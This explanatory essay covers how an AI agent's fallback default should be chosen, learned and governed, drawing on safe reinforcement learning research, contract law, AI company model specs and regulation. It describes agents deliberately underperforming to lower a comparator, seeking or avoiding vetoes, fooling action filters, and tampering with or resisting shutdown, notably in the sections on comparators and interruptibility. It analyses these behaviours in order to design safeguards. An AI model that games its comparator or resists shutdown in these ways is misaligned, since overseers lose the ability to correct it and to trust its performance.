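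Suppose the tank has no shut-off valve, so the only alternative to opening the outlet is a £10,000 overflow. This time, both models give a 50% chance that the channel is blocked. Opening the valve has an expected cost of £7,500 under each, so the gate approves it. The agent then notices a warning light beside the channel, green for clear and red for blocked. According to one model, the light is right 90% of the time. According to the other, someone wired it backwards, so it is right only 10% of the time. These are the expected costs of opening the valve:

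| | Before looking | Light is green | Light is red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light right 90% of the time | £7,500 | £1,500 | £13,500 |
| Light right 10% of the time | £7,500 | £13,500 | £1,500 |

Whichever colour the agent sees, one model now predicts a cost above £10,000. That prediction blocks the action, so looking at the light causes the tank to overflow. The colour doesn't help the agent choose between the models either, since both predict that the light will be green half the time.

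This effect is called dilation. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) defines it as the range of probabilities for an event widening whatever the agent observes. Here, the chance of a blocked channel goes from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) cites 1993 work on dilation by Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman, and shows that a decision maker can sometimes do much better by ignoring information. The opposite effect is harder to guarantee. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives conditions under which no experiment is certain to narrow the range if the agent updates in the usual way.

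One remedy is for the gate to approve a complete plan before the agent looks. Iskandar proves that information never reduces the best guaranteed result if the agent chooses its plan in advance and is free to choose one that ignores what it sees. In the example, the plan "open the valve whatever the colour" has an expected cost of £7,500 under both models, so the gate approves it. The agent then has to follow the plan even though one model would rule it out once the agent has seen the light. That is reasonable here because both models already covered either colour when the gate approved the plan. It would be reckless if the agent saw something that neither model covered, such as a person in the channel.

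A better remedy, if there is time, is to test the instrument first. If the agent can find out how the light is wired, its models will agree on what a green light means.

### How small steps add up

If the agent can undo each step with certainty and without using any resources, it can always undo a long series of them. Most real steps are harder to undo. If each has an independent 1% chance of being impossible to undo, the chance that at least one of 69 steps is permanent is about 50%. The resources needed to undo the steps also add up, and the time limit for undoing an early step may expire while the agent is still taking later ones.

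Kang and colleagues' gate scores a sequence by its weakest step, so 20 steps that each score 0.9 get the same score as a single 0.9 step. They don't present the scores as probabilities, but if each score were an independent chance of undoing that step, the agent would have only a 12% chance of undoing all 20.

Small differences can also build up when the agent accepts a state that is "as good" as the earlier one. After each test in the tank case, the agent closes the valve and the inflow replaces the 2 litres within 24 seconds, so everything looks normal to the agent. But if the channel is blocked, the water stays in it. After five tests the channel is full, and the next rain floods it. A gate that compares each test only with the moment before it would classify each test as harmless.

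Moldovan and Abbeel describe two policies that begin with the same action and pass through the same state. One is safe at δ = 0.8, while the other keeps repeating an action until it is certain to end in a trap. They conclude that safety depends on the whole policy, including how often the agent visits a state. Their definition also measures return to a fixed home state, so the standard does not shift with every step.

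### Choosing a step

These points suggest a procedure for an agent whose models disagree:

1. Before a test, record which results would rule out which models. If the models disagree about how to interpret a result, choose another test.
2. Put the test through the gate together with the wait for its result and the fallback that would follow. Include harm to everyone affected, and set a limit on the loss that the test may cause under any model.
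3. Check that the result will arrive while the fallback still works, assuming the fastest drift that any model predicts.
4. Check that a single way of returning to the original starting state works under every model.
5. Compare the remaining tests by their chance of settling the disagreement under the model that rates that chance lowest, and choose the test with the highest. If two are equal, choose the one with the smaller effect.
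6. Stop after a fixed number of tests, or earlier if their combined effect reaches a limit, and take the fallback.

A step taken only to gain time doesn't need to help the agent distinguish between its models, but the agent should have a reason to expect something useful to happen in that time, such as the operator's arrival.

In the tank case, the channel has room for five tests, but the rising water leaves time for only two. If the inflow could jump to 9 litres a minute, one test could take the level to 85 litres and a second would cause an overflow. A single reading can't rule out either model, so the agent should skip testing and close the inlet at once.

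The agent shouldn't reset the count just because the valve is closed and the tank looks the same as before. Someone has to confirm that the channel is empty.

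## Letting the agent learn its own default

In the designs so far, somebody chose the default, or the rule that produces it, before the agent started work. She can't foresee every state in which the agent will need it. Closing the tank's inlet is no help if the inlet valve has jammed, and the float switch has no setting for people in the channel. The agent could instead learn what to do when its models disagree:

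- It can imitate past operators by copying what they did when something went wrong.
- It can train a separate recovery policy, which aims only to get back to safety while another policy does the task.
- It can re-estimate its default from its own recent behaviour, so that the default is whatever it has usually done lately.

A robot can combine the first two approaches. In *SEVI* (2026), the robot learns a recovery policy from recorded corrections before it starts work, and a penalty keeps the policy close to what the demonstrators did. *SEVI* advises against learning recovery on the job, because a robot needs recovery actions when it is about to fail, and experimenting at that point can break it.

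### Training a recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave a robot two policies. The task policy proposes actions and cares only about the task. A second network estimates the risk that an action will lead to a violation, such as hitting a wall:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t, a_t) = c_t + (1 - c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,E\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big].$$

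Here $c_t$ is 1 if the robot is already in violation and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ makes later violations count for less. If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.8, a collision that is certain in three steps gives a risk of 0.51, and one that is certain in ten steps gives 0.11. When the risk of a proposed action is above a limit, the recovery policy acts instead, and its only objective is to minimize the estimated risk.

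Both the risk estimate and the recovery policy start from recorded violations. For the navigation tasks, the researchers collected these by placing the agent in different spots and steering it towards the nearest obstacle. They compared methods by the ratio of completed tasks to violations. Their method's ratio was 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method's in six simulated tasks, and three times higher on a real surgical robot arm.

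In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. The robot had predicted the trouble but couldn't get out of it, so it needed either a better recovery policy or one that took over sooner, while the robot was still in its safe set. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a human supervisor where recovery is too hard to learn.

Learning can enlarge the safe set. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two defaults for a drone that has to fly a loop, one worked out analytically and one learned. These are the shares of states from which each default brought the drone back to a region already known to be safe:

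| Where the drone starts | Analytic default | Learned default |
|---|---|---|
| Near the ceiling | 35.5% | 69.3% |
| Below the unsafe top of the loop | 47.3% | 78.6% |
| Elsewhere along the route | 77.7% | 96.1% |
| All states tested | 60% | 84% |

The larger safe set also improved the drone's flying. Other methods that never broke the safety limits had smaller or less suitable safe sets and made the drone cut the loop short.

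A learned default still needs the check that earlier sections applied to fixed defaults. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) counts a state as recoverable if the backup policy is very likely to return the system to a certified region within a set number of steps. But this check relies on a learned model of the environment, which may be wrong in the same states as the default.

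A recovery policy protects some robots much more than others. In *SafeExplorer*, Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026) trained three simulated walking robots, each with a fixed recovery controller. During training, the robots fell 255, 43 and 21 times less often than under a standard learning method with no recovery controller. On the Ant robot, 8.7% of recoveries still ended in a fall. If recoveries are independent, a robot with that failure rate has a 60% chance of falling at least once in ten recoveries.

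### When the comparator falls

Learning the default causes a new problem if the default is also the comparator, the option that a proposal must beat. Suppose the tank agent's default is its usual routine for running the tank. Each day gets a score, and the score to beat is the average over the last ten days on which the agent followed the routine, which is 5. The agent then proposes a different way to run the tank, and model 1 vetoes it.

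Over the next ten days, the routine scores 5 on five days and only 1 on the other five, so the average falls to 3:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Verdict on the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 4 | 6 | 7 | |
| Default before the bad days | 5 | 5 | 5 | vetoed |
| Default after the bad days | 3 | 3 | 3 | passes |

If model 1 is right, the tank now scores 4 a day, which is worse than the old default.

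A faulty pump could cause this by accident. But an agent rewarded for each accepted proposal gains from the bad days, so training will favour behaviour that causes them. Three bad days would be enough, because they lower the average to 3.8. Even an agent whose reward is the daily score may gain. It loses 12 points over the three bad days, but if model 3 is right, the proposal then earns 2 points a day more than the old routine, which makes up the loss in six days.

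If the gate checks proposals but exempts the default, it won't stop the agent from opening the valve a little late every day, because the agent is doing its usual routine badly rather than making a proposal.

Good days raise the standard a proposal must meet, even if the routine itself is no better than before. If a dry spell lifts the average to 6.5, for example, models 1 and 2 both veto the proposal. An agent that aims to get proposals approved therefore has a reason to avoid doing too well, like a salesman who holds back in a good month so that his manager won't raise his target.

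An agent gains from a weaker default under a comparative gate, but from a stronger one when the default serves only as a fallback. *RECREG* (2026) trains a backup policy alongside a task policy, and lets the task policy act wherever the backup could keep the system safe with high enough probability. As the backup improves, the task policy can act in more situations.

### Avoiding the default, or seeking it

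An agent can also change how often the default takes over. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and the owner then has to shut the robot down and bring it indoors, so it earns nothing. Fetching a box is therefore worth only 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay inside. The owner wanted the boxes brought in, but her interventions changed what the robot learned.

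Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Many agents keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run value of each action in each state, and after every step move it towards a target. Two common rules use different targets:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r_t + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s_{t+1}, a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}).$$

Q-learning values the next state by the best action available there, while Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes, $a_{t+1}$. If a default takes over in that state, $a_{t+1}$ is the default's action, so Sarsa gives the state a lower value and the agent learns to avoid it.

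In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, an agent can move back and forth between two states and earn 1 a step, or stay in the first state and earn 0.9. With a discount factor of 0.5, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. An override in the second state forces the agent, at least half the time, to take an action that earns nothing. This lowers the value of moving below 1.75, so an agent that takes the overrides into account stays in the first state forever, while Q-learning's estimate for moving remains 2.

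Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and Sarsa doesn't. Sarsa gains it if the agent's updates replace the next action, $a_{t+1}$, with one drawn from its own policy.

The proof requires the override to fail sometimes, because the agent must sometimes take a forbidden action to learn what it is worth. In one schedule from the paper, an override fails at step t with probability up to $c/\log t$, where c is between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the probability of failure can still be about 7% at the millionth step. In a gated agent, each failure would let a vetoed action go ahead. A designer might accept that in a simulator but not when people are standing in the channel.

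In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to any rule that changes an agent's actions. They distinguish two ways an agent can get around such a rule. It can steer towards states where the rule interferes less, for example by hiding from its overseer or disabling an off switch, or it can shape its proposals so that they don't trigger the rule. They cite an earlier experiment in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled a learned filter on its actions. A gate built from learned models could have the same weakness.

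Agents that search directly for the policy with the highest total reward have both incentives, while Q-learning has neither. The corrected version of Sarsa also ignores overrides, even though it is on-policy. Langlois and Everitt therefore correct the common explanation that a rule ignores overrides because it is off-policy, meaning that it can learn about one policy while following another.

An agent that ignores its default also fails to notice when it has damaged itself, because damage changes its actions just as an override does. It may also keep proposing actions that the gate has already vetoed. *RECREG* warns that a task policy can get stuck on unsafe actions with high rewards unless something corrects it. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved a similar problem by relabelling their data. When the recovery policy took over, they recorded the action that the task policy had proposed, along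 with what happened next. The robot rarely finished its task without this relabelling, which taught the task policy what the recovery policy would do for it. An agent that knows this can also learn to seek or avoid recovery.

Veto-seeking is a problem if the default does the job well. Suppose a veto gives control of the tank to an expert who scores 8 a day, and the agent is credited with that score. The agent then has a reason to propose actions it expects its models to reject.

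Some avoidance is welcome, since a walking robot that avoids states where its recovery controller has to step in will seldom stumble. Avoidance is harmful when the agent interferes with the override itself. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites work from the same year in which some language models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. *The Law of Stop* (2026) summarises theorems showing that agents that meet fairly modest conditions often try to prevent, or cause, the pressing of their shutdown button, even when doing so leaves them worse off in other ways. The problem is worse with patient agents, as in the tank example, where an agent that ignored the next week would gain nothing from three bad days.

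Q-learning would not remove the incentive to lower the comparator. The results about Q-learning assume that rewards depend on the state and the agent's action. If the designer rewards the agent for each approval, the reward also depends on the comparator, so a Q-learning agent will learn to lower it to get more approvals.

### Learning processes that an agent can influence

A learned comparator is a standard that the agent helps to write. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied a more general version of the problem, in which an agent learns its goal while it pursues it. They call a learning process uninfluenceable if the agent's history $h$ matters only as evidence about which world $\mu$ it is in:

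$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h),$$

where $R$ is the goal, written as a reward function. A weaker property, unriggability, requires only that the agent's choices make no difference to what it will learn on average.

In one example, a child learns whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking a parent. An agent on a small grid can collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor. Each step reduces its reward by 0.1. The mother's answer is correct, and the agent can learn in advance what each parent would say.

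- If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", an agent with an uninfluenceable process takes the money at once and scores 9.9. An agent with a riggable process walks to the mother first to hear the answer it could already predict, and scores 9.5.
- If both would say "doctor", the second agent avoids asking. Until it asks, it counts each goal as half right, so it takes the money and credits itself with 4.9. Its true score is −0.1, when it could have had 0.9.

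In the first case, the detour makes the agent worse off whichever career is right. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when some relabelling of its goals would make the agent give up reward on every goal with certainty. The tank agent's bad days fit this pattern because they lower the score under all three models, and the agent accepts them to change the standard.

An agent can still exploit the learning process even if it is unriggable. Suppose an agent's goal is to win at chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black. Before the toss, the agent can reverse its goal. A win for white and a win for black are still equally likely to be the goal, so the process is unriggable, but the agent can now succeed by losing on purpose. Similarly, a comparator can be right on average but too low when the agent has something to propose.

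The paper's remedy is to have the agent learn from what would have happened without its influence. If an agent is told to pursue the goal that somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write that goal itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if it is told instead to pursue the goal that somebody would have written had the agent never been switched on.

### Incentives that appear when training changes

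A designer might try to solve this by training the agent to care only about today's reward, since the benefit of a lower comparator comes later. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether such training works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. An incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the agent's performance, and hidden if the agent learns as though the incentive weren't there. They wanted to know what causes a hidden incentive to start affecting what the agent learns.

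In one test, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point, much as a bad day at the tank makes later approvals easier. An agent that maximizes only its current reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the agents almost never did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of learners from the best fifth. The agents often learned to cooperate, although each was still learning only from its immediate reward. A firm could do the same thing without noticing if it ran 100 tank agents and every month replaced the 20 that had the fewest proposals approved with copies of the 20 that had the most. Agents whose routines happen to run badly get more proposals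 approved, so the copying would spread bad routines even if no agent planned ahead.

Q-learning also failed, even though it involved no copying. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It couldn't observe its previous move, and because it tended to repeat itself, cooperation usually followed cooperation and so seemed to earn more reward. Orseau and Armstrong's proof assumes that the agent observes the full state, so it doesn't cover an agent that can't observe how its past behaviour has set its current comparator.

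Krueger and colleagues proposed moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its investment. This reduced cooperation almost to the ordinary level, except with small populations and very frequent copying, where it still reached 20%. The method didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the system more accurate but also changed its users' interests faster. A method that passes a simple test of incentives may therefore fail in a more realistic setting.

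### Keeping the default out of the agent's reach

The simplest remedy is to learn the default first and then freeze it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that freezing reduces performance fairly little. In a task where the robot lifts one block without toppling others, performance fell much less when they stopped updating the recovery policy and risk estimate during the task than when they skipped the training beforehand. About 1,000 recorded steps were enough for that training to give good results. A frozen default can't get worse after a bad week, and the designer can test the exact version the agent will use. But like any fixed policy, it can become outdated, and freezing it doesn't stop the agent from seeking or avoiding the states in which the default takes over.

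Training the default on a separate objective lets it keep improving. A recovery policy trained only to reduce risk gets no reward when proposals pass. But the two policies are not fully separate, because they learn from the same experience, and the task policy's actions largely determine which states that experience covers. If the tank agent never lets the level rise above 60 litres, the recovery policy has no training data at 90 litres.

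A third option is to fix the comparator and let only the fallback learn. In the tank example, the comparator would then stay at 5 however badly the routine ran, so the agent would gain nothing from the bad days. But if a worn pump had permanently reduced the routine to 3, a comparator of 5 would still block the proposal, even though the proposal's 4, 6 or 7 would now be an improvement under every model.

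Armstrong and colleagues' counterfactual method can distinguish the two cases. The comparator becomes the score a fixed policy, such as the old float switch, would have achieved with this week's inflow and the pump in its present condition. A worn pump lowers that score, but a valve the agent opened late doesn't. The agent has to calculate the score under each plausible model, using measurements it can't affect. If it can close the inlet valve, for example, the inflow meter has to be upstream of that valve.

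Having an outside reviewer approve each update helps with any of these remedies. Small losses add up, as they do in a series of tests. Twelve updates that each lower performance by 2% together lower it by more than a fifth. The reviewer should therefore compare each new default with the one people first approved. She should also keep the earlier versions, so that the agent can go back to one that scored 5 when the current one scores 3.

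Approval has to be out of the agent's reach too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build override mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop, where the agent can't tamper with them. The software that stores and updates the default needs the same protection. Even then, the agent can influence the reviewer through what it shows her. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while the agent runs. The reviewer should therefore judge an update from the tank's own meters and from tests in states she picks, including levels the agent has been avoiding.

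## Who should set the default: developer, operator or user

A person has to approve an agent's default action, whether the agent learns it or follows a fixed one. The developer who builds the agent, the operator who installs it and the user who gives it tasks all have a claim to make that decision.

### What each of them knows

The developer's best argument for setting the default is that she sees many sites. Suppose a fault makes the tank agent misjudge the inflow once every 10,000 years of operation. A landlord with one tank will almost certainly never see it, but a developer with 5,000 tanks should see it about every two years. She can also simulate rare situations. And she knows how the gate works, for example that two of the plausible models use the same rainfall data and tend to be wrong together.

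The developer doesn't know the site where the agent will run. Closing the water inlet overnight does little harm in an office but a great deal in a dialysis clinic, and the same software may run both. Her own interests can also affect her choice. Stopping or handing over leaves somebody else to deal with the consequences, and often to take the blame, so she may choose those defaults too readily. Competition can push her the other way, because buyers dislike a product that keeps stopping.

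The operator knows the consequences of stopping the agent. If the agent manages a water tank, for example, the operator knows that the tank also feeds the sprinklers and that the weekend caretaker lives an hour away. The operator can also test the fallback on site. But operators seldom know how the agent fails, and a year without trouble is almost no evidence about rare faults.

The landlord has a conflict of interest. Suppose that closing the inlet for the night would cost him £400, while leaving it open carries a 5% chance of a flood that would cost him £2,000 and the shopkeeper below £8,000. Leaving it open has an expected cost of £500, so closing it is better overall. But the landlord bears only £100 of that £500, so he does better by leaving it open. The prospect of being sued brings his expected cost closer to the total if the shopkeeper can prove her case.

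The user has the strongest claim to set the default when the consequences fall mainly on her. If an agent's models disagree about whether she would prefer a middle seat or a later flight, neither the developer nor the airline can answer for her. However, to choose a default she has to imagine a failure she has never seen, and she may be asleep or ill when the default takes effect. Her choice can also harm other people. A resident who tells his heating agent to switch everything off after a fault saves fuel, but a pipe may freeze and flood the flat below.

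The shopkeeper, the neighbour and the people downstream are not the developer, the operator or the user. They have no access to the settings and no contract with the developer, and they can't object to a default they have never heard of. One way to include such people is to survey a large sample of the public. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about how the company's models should behave. Respondents largely agreed with the company's existing rules, and it changed some of the rules where they didn't. A survey like this can inform a default that is the same everywhere, but the landlord would still have to ask the shopkeeper to find out that she keeps her stock on the floor.

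### Defaults that make people speak up

Lawyers have a theory of who should have to specify the terms a contract leaves out. Courts fill these gaps with default rules. Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued in 1989 that a court can sometimes use a penalty default instead of the term most parties would have chosen. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, defines a penalty default as one that is undesirable to at least one of the parties. Such a default is meant to make people reveal what they know by writing their own term.

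The standard illustration is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case of 1854. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken crankshaft for replacement, and the mill stood idle. The court held that he didn't owe the mill its lost profits, because he had no reason to expect that loss. A miller with a lot to lose therefore has a reason to tell the carrier, who can take more care or charge more. American sales law has a starker example. A court can supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one, but it generally won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity, so the default quantity is in effect zero.

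An agent that halts until its operator specifies a fallback works the same way. Few operators want an agent that does nothing, so most have to choose a fallback.

Whether this is better than a default that suits most sites depends on how many operators would fail to correct a default that was wrong for them. Suppose a developer sells the tank agent to 1,000 buildings. Closing the inlet is a good fallback in 900 and a bad one in the other 100, where it will eventually cause an average of £20,000 of harm per building. Specifying a fallback costs an operator £50 in time.

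| | Everyone who should specify a fallback does | Three of the 100 forget |
|---|---|---|
| Default is to close the inlet | £5,000 | £64,850 |
| Agent halts until told | £50,000 | £50,000 |

Using the default that most operators want is much cheaper if operators pay attention. If three or more of the 100 operators don't, requiring every operator to choose is cheaper, assuming they choose correctly.

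The timing of a halt also matters, because halting is a sensible way to get the landlord to specify a fallback only while someone else is still doing the job. If the agent refuses to start work at installation, the night attendant is still there, and the landlord has to keep paying her until it starts. If the agent starts work and halts only when its models first disagree, the attendant has gone, and the penalty falls on the shopkeeper, who loses her stock even though she had no information to give.

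Operators may also give useless answers. A landlord in a hurry can type "close the inlet" to get past the setup screen. The developer will learn more by asking for facts, such as how long the caretaker takes to arrive, and by making the landlord run the fallback once before the agent starts.

Some operators will stay quiet because disclosing the information would hurt them more than the penalty. Legal scholars have raised this objection to the rule in *Hadley*, since a miller who reveals that his losses would be unusually high may have to pay more than the price everybody else pays. Similarly, a landlord who admits that people work downstream may face a higher fee or a refusal to install the agent. Boardman notes that major scholars have disagreed about which legal rules, if any, count as penalty defaults, so designers are borrowing an argument about incentives rather than a method that courts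 have shown to work.

Ben-Shahar (2009), in *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules*, instead considers filling gaps with terms that favour the party with more bargaining power. He reasons that some missing terms, such as the price, only determine how the parties divide the gains, so no single term is the most efficient. Some questions about fallbacks are like this, such as whether the developer or the landlord pays for call-outs. But where the water goes is a different kind of question, because the water may reach people who took no part in the bargain.

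### When a default is good advice

People often keep a default because they assume that someone chose it for a reason. Gilboa and Wang defend this in *Rational Status Quo* (2018). An employee who knows little about pensions may do well to accept the contribution rate already on the form if the form's designers made the most common choice the default, because she is then learning from colleagues who chose for themselves.

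In their model, the decision maker has a theory $t_0$, under which the status quo is the best choice available, and some rival theories. Each theory gives a probability $t(c)$ to every type of case $c$, and $I(c)$ is the number of such cases so far. She keeps the status quo as long as

$$\prod_c t_0(c)^{I(c)} \ge \prod_c t(c)^{I(c)} \quad \text{for every rival theory } t,$$

which means that no rival makes the evidence more likely.

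Suppose a landlord expects 70% of other landlords to have chosen closing the inlet as their default if it is the best one for buildings like his, and 40% if it isn't. He finds that six out of ten chose it. That result is 1.8 times as likely if closing the inlet is the best default, so he keeps it. If only five had chosen it, the result would be more likely if closing the inlet isn't the best default, and he should look into the alternatives.

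Gilboa and Wang point out that the inference is unwarranted if the earlier choosers gave the problem little thought or followed their colleagues. Suppose five of the six in the example copied the sixth. The landlord then has only five independent choices, one for closing the inlet and four against. This evidence is about nine times as likely under the rival theory, so the list now counts against the default.

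Users can also be wrong to infer that a default is the developer's recommendation. She may have chosen a no-op to limit her own liability, which is no evidence that it is the best action for the tank. Sometimes the default is just a setting left over from a test version. The inference is most misleading with a penalty default, which the developer made unattractive on purpose so that someone would replace it. A landlord who leaves the agent set to halt because "the manufacturer must know best" has misread such a default. The developer can prevent these mistakes by labelling each default as a recommendation, a placeholder or a prompt to choose, and by stating which sites she had in mind.

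### The rules AI companies write

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document, the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, instructions have had five levels of authority since September 2025, from highest to lowest: Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. "Developer" here means a business that builds a product on OpenAI's models, so it is closer to an "operator" as used above. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, developers and users can't override a fairly small set of rules but can override a larger set of defaults.

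OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that it keeps the same division of authority: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. One change directly affects fallbacks. The principle that an agent should prefer reversible approaches and minimise disruption has moved from the root level to the user level. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets this move because users can explicitly override user-level principles, although he cites a view that it makes no practical difference. At worst, a user could switch off a default that also protects other people, unless a higher-level rule covers the case.

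The new version also has examples of agents that should stop. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one that books a business trip after agreeing on a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours. It may not exceed either limit, even to serve the user. In another example, the agent tries to get a $150 airline fee waived and learns that only bereaved passengers qualify. It has to report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. The only harm from waiting in these examples is that a fare may rise.

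The unbreakable rules are mostly prohibitions, and an agent can usually obey a prohibition by doing nothing. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic notes that refusing always satisfies the hard constraints, a short list of things Claude must never do, but warns that refusal isn't automatically safe in other respects. It compares Claude to a surgeon with doubts about an operation, who should decline it beforehand rather than walk out halfway through. On long tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to keep working while waiting for an answer, and to pause before doing anything destructive.

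Much like OpenAI, Anthropic sets the outer bounds, lets operators adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and lets users adjust it further as far as operators allow. Some protections for users hold whatever the operator wants. For example, an operator can restrict what Claude does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere, and refer them to emergency services if someone's life is at risk.

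These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models don't always behave that way. OpenAI said its current models don't yet fully reflect its updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A hospital or landlord that needs a dependable fallback should build it into software separate from the model and test it there.

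### The rules governments write

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers, who develop systems, and deployers, who use them. Article 14 covers human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider builds in oversight measures where feasible and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to override its output and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans.

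Article 14 is worded as if a safe state exists. For a system without one, the Act doesn't specify whether the provider or the deployer should choose the fallback, though the provider has to assess and reduce the risks before selling the system.

These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment and safety components in the water supply. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts, the new date is 2 August 2028.

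Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is more specific about roles because it deals with only one kind of machine. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives itself. The Act provides for licensed operators on journeys where nobody in the vehicle has to be ready to drive. On other journeys, the vehicle has a "user-in-charge". As under Regulation No. 157, the car can issue a demand for her to take control, and it must deal safely with the situation if she doesn't respond. She has a duty to respond, but she can't choose what the car does if she fails to.

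The Act also requires ministers to consult groups that represent road users when they write a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Pedestrians can't set a car's fallback, but this gives them representation when ministers set the standard it has to meet. In 2025, the government said it expected to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

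### Testing a layered arrangement

All these texts divide the decision into layers. In a simple version for fallbacks, the developer sets limits, the operator chooses a fallback within them, and the user can stop the agent whenever stopping is safe.

Suppose a hospital agent adjusts a pump that delivers noradrenaline, a drug that maintains a patient's blood pressure. The drug wears off within minutes, so stopping the pump could kill the patient. His blood pressure starts to fall while the pump is running. Some of the agent's models predict that a higher dose will help, but others predict that he is bleeding and that a higher dose will harm him.

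The developer might require that the fallback never stops the pump, never exceeds a maximum rate and always sounds an alarm. Within those limits, the hospital chooses to hold the last approved rate until a nurse comes. That works only while there is drug in the syringe, so the developer adds a rule that the low-syringe alarm must sound early enough for someone to replace it. At 12 millilitres an hour, the pump uses 0.2 millilitres a minute. If a nurse in intensive care needs five minutes to respond and change the syringe, the alarm has to sound with at least 1 millilitre left. On a ward at night, where this takes 17 minutes, it has to sound with at least 3.4 millilitres left. The hospital has to supply these times because the developer can't know them, but it might not have thought of the rule itself.

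The agent's user is the nurse at the bedside. Her stop button should end the agent's adjustments and leave the pump running at its present rate under her control, because cutting the power would also stop the treatment. The patient can't press the button himself, so if he has refused the treatment, his doctors have to act on that. No setting on the agent can replace their decision.

The arrangement works less well at home. Suppose an agent runs the boiler in an upstairs flat, and on a freezing day a sensor gives odd readings. Some models predict a carbon monoxide leak, while others predict a faulty sensor. The resident owns the flat and installed the agent herself, so she is both operator and user, and nobody between her and the developer has studied the site.

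If the agent refused to start until the owner specified a fallback, she would probably guess, since few people know how quickly their home cools. The developer has to supply a default that suits most homes, such as turning the boiler off and calling the owner, and to ask only for things the owner knows, such as whether anyone else has a key and how soon that person could come. The agent can work out the rest from its own records. If it estimates that the pipes will be at risk after 14 hours without heating, and the neighbour with the key is away until the weekend, it also needs to shut off the water, so that a burst pipe would release only the water already in the system. Shutting off the water requires a motorised valve, which the developer should mention before the sale.

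Several people may share a home whose heating the agent controls. If a teenager turns the agent off because his room is too hot, his grandmother's room goes cold. A rule that the user can always stop the agent doesn't specify which user, so the household needs to decide who may turn off heating that someone else depends on.

### Who decides when stopping is not safe

Suppose the resident is abroad and taps "stop" on her phone because she is tired of the messages. The boiler is off and the water is still on, so the pipes may freeze and flood the neighbour below if the agent obeys at once. If it refuses, she has an agent in her home that she can't turn off.

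One reason to let the agent decide is that it may be the only party that knows the temperature of the pipes. But an agent with faulty models could wrongly conclude that stopping is dangerous, and that is when people most need the stop button to work. An agent that gains from staying on would also have a reason to conclude that stopping is always dangerous. According to thezvi, a section of OpenAI's new Model Spec states that the model should support correction and shutdown, and should flag any disagreement instead of acting on it.

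Letting the user alone set the default respects her authority over her own home, but she has no right to risk damaging her neighbour's ceiling. A better arrangement would let her make the agent stop, but have it do so at a safe point. A bus driver likewise has to stop when a passenger rings the bell, but he waits until the next bus stop rather than stopping in the middle of a junction.

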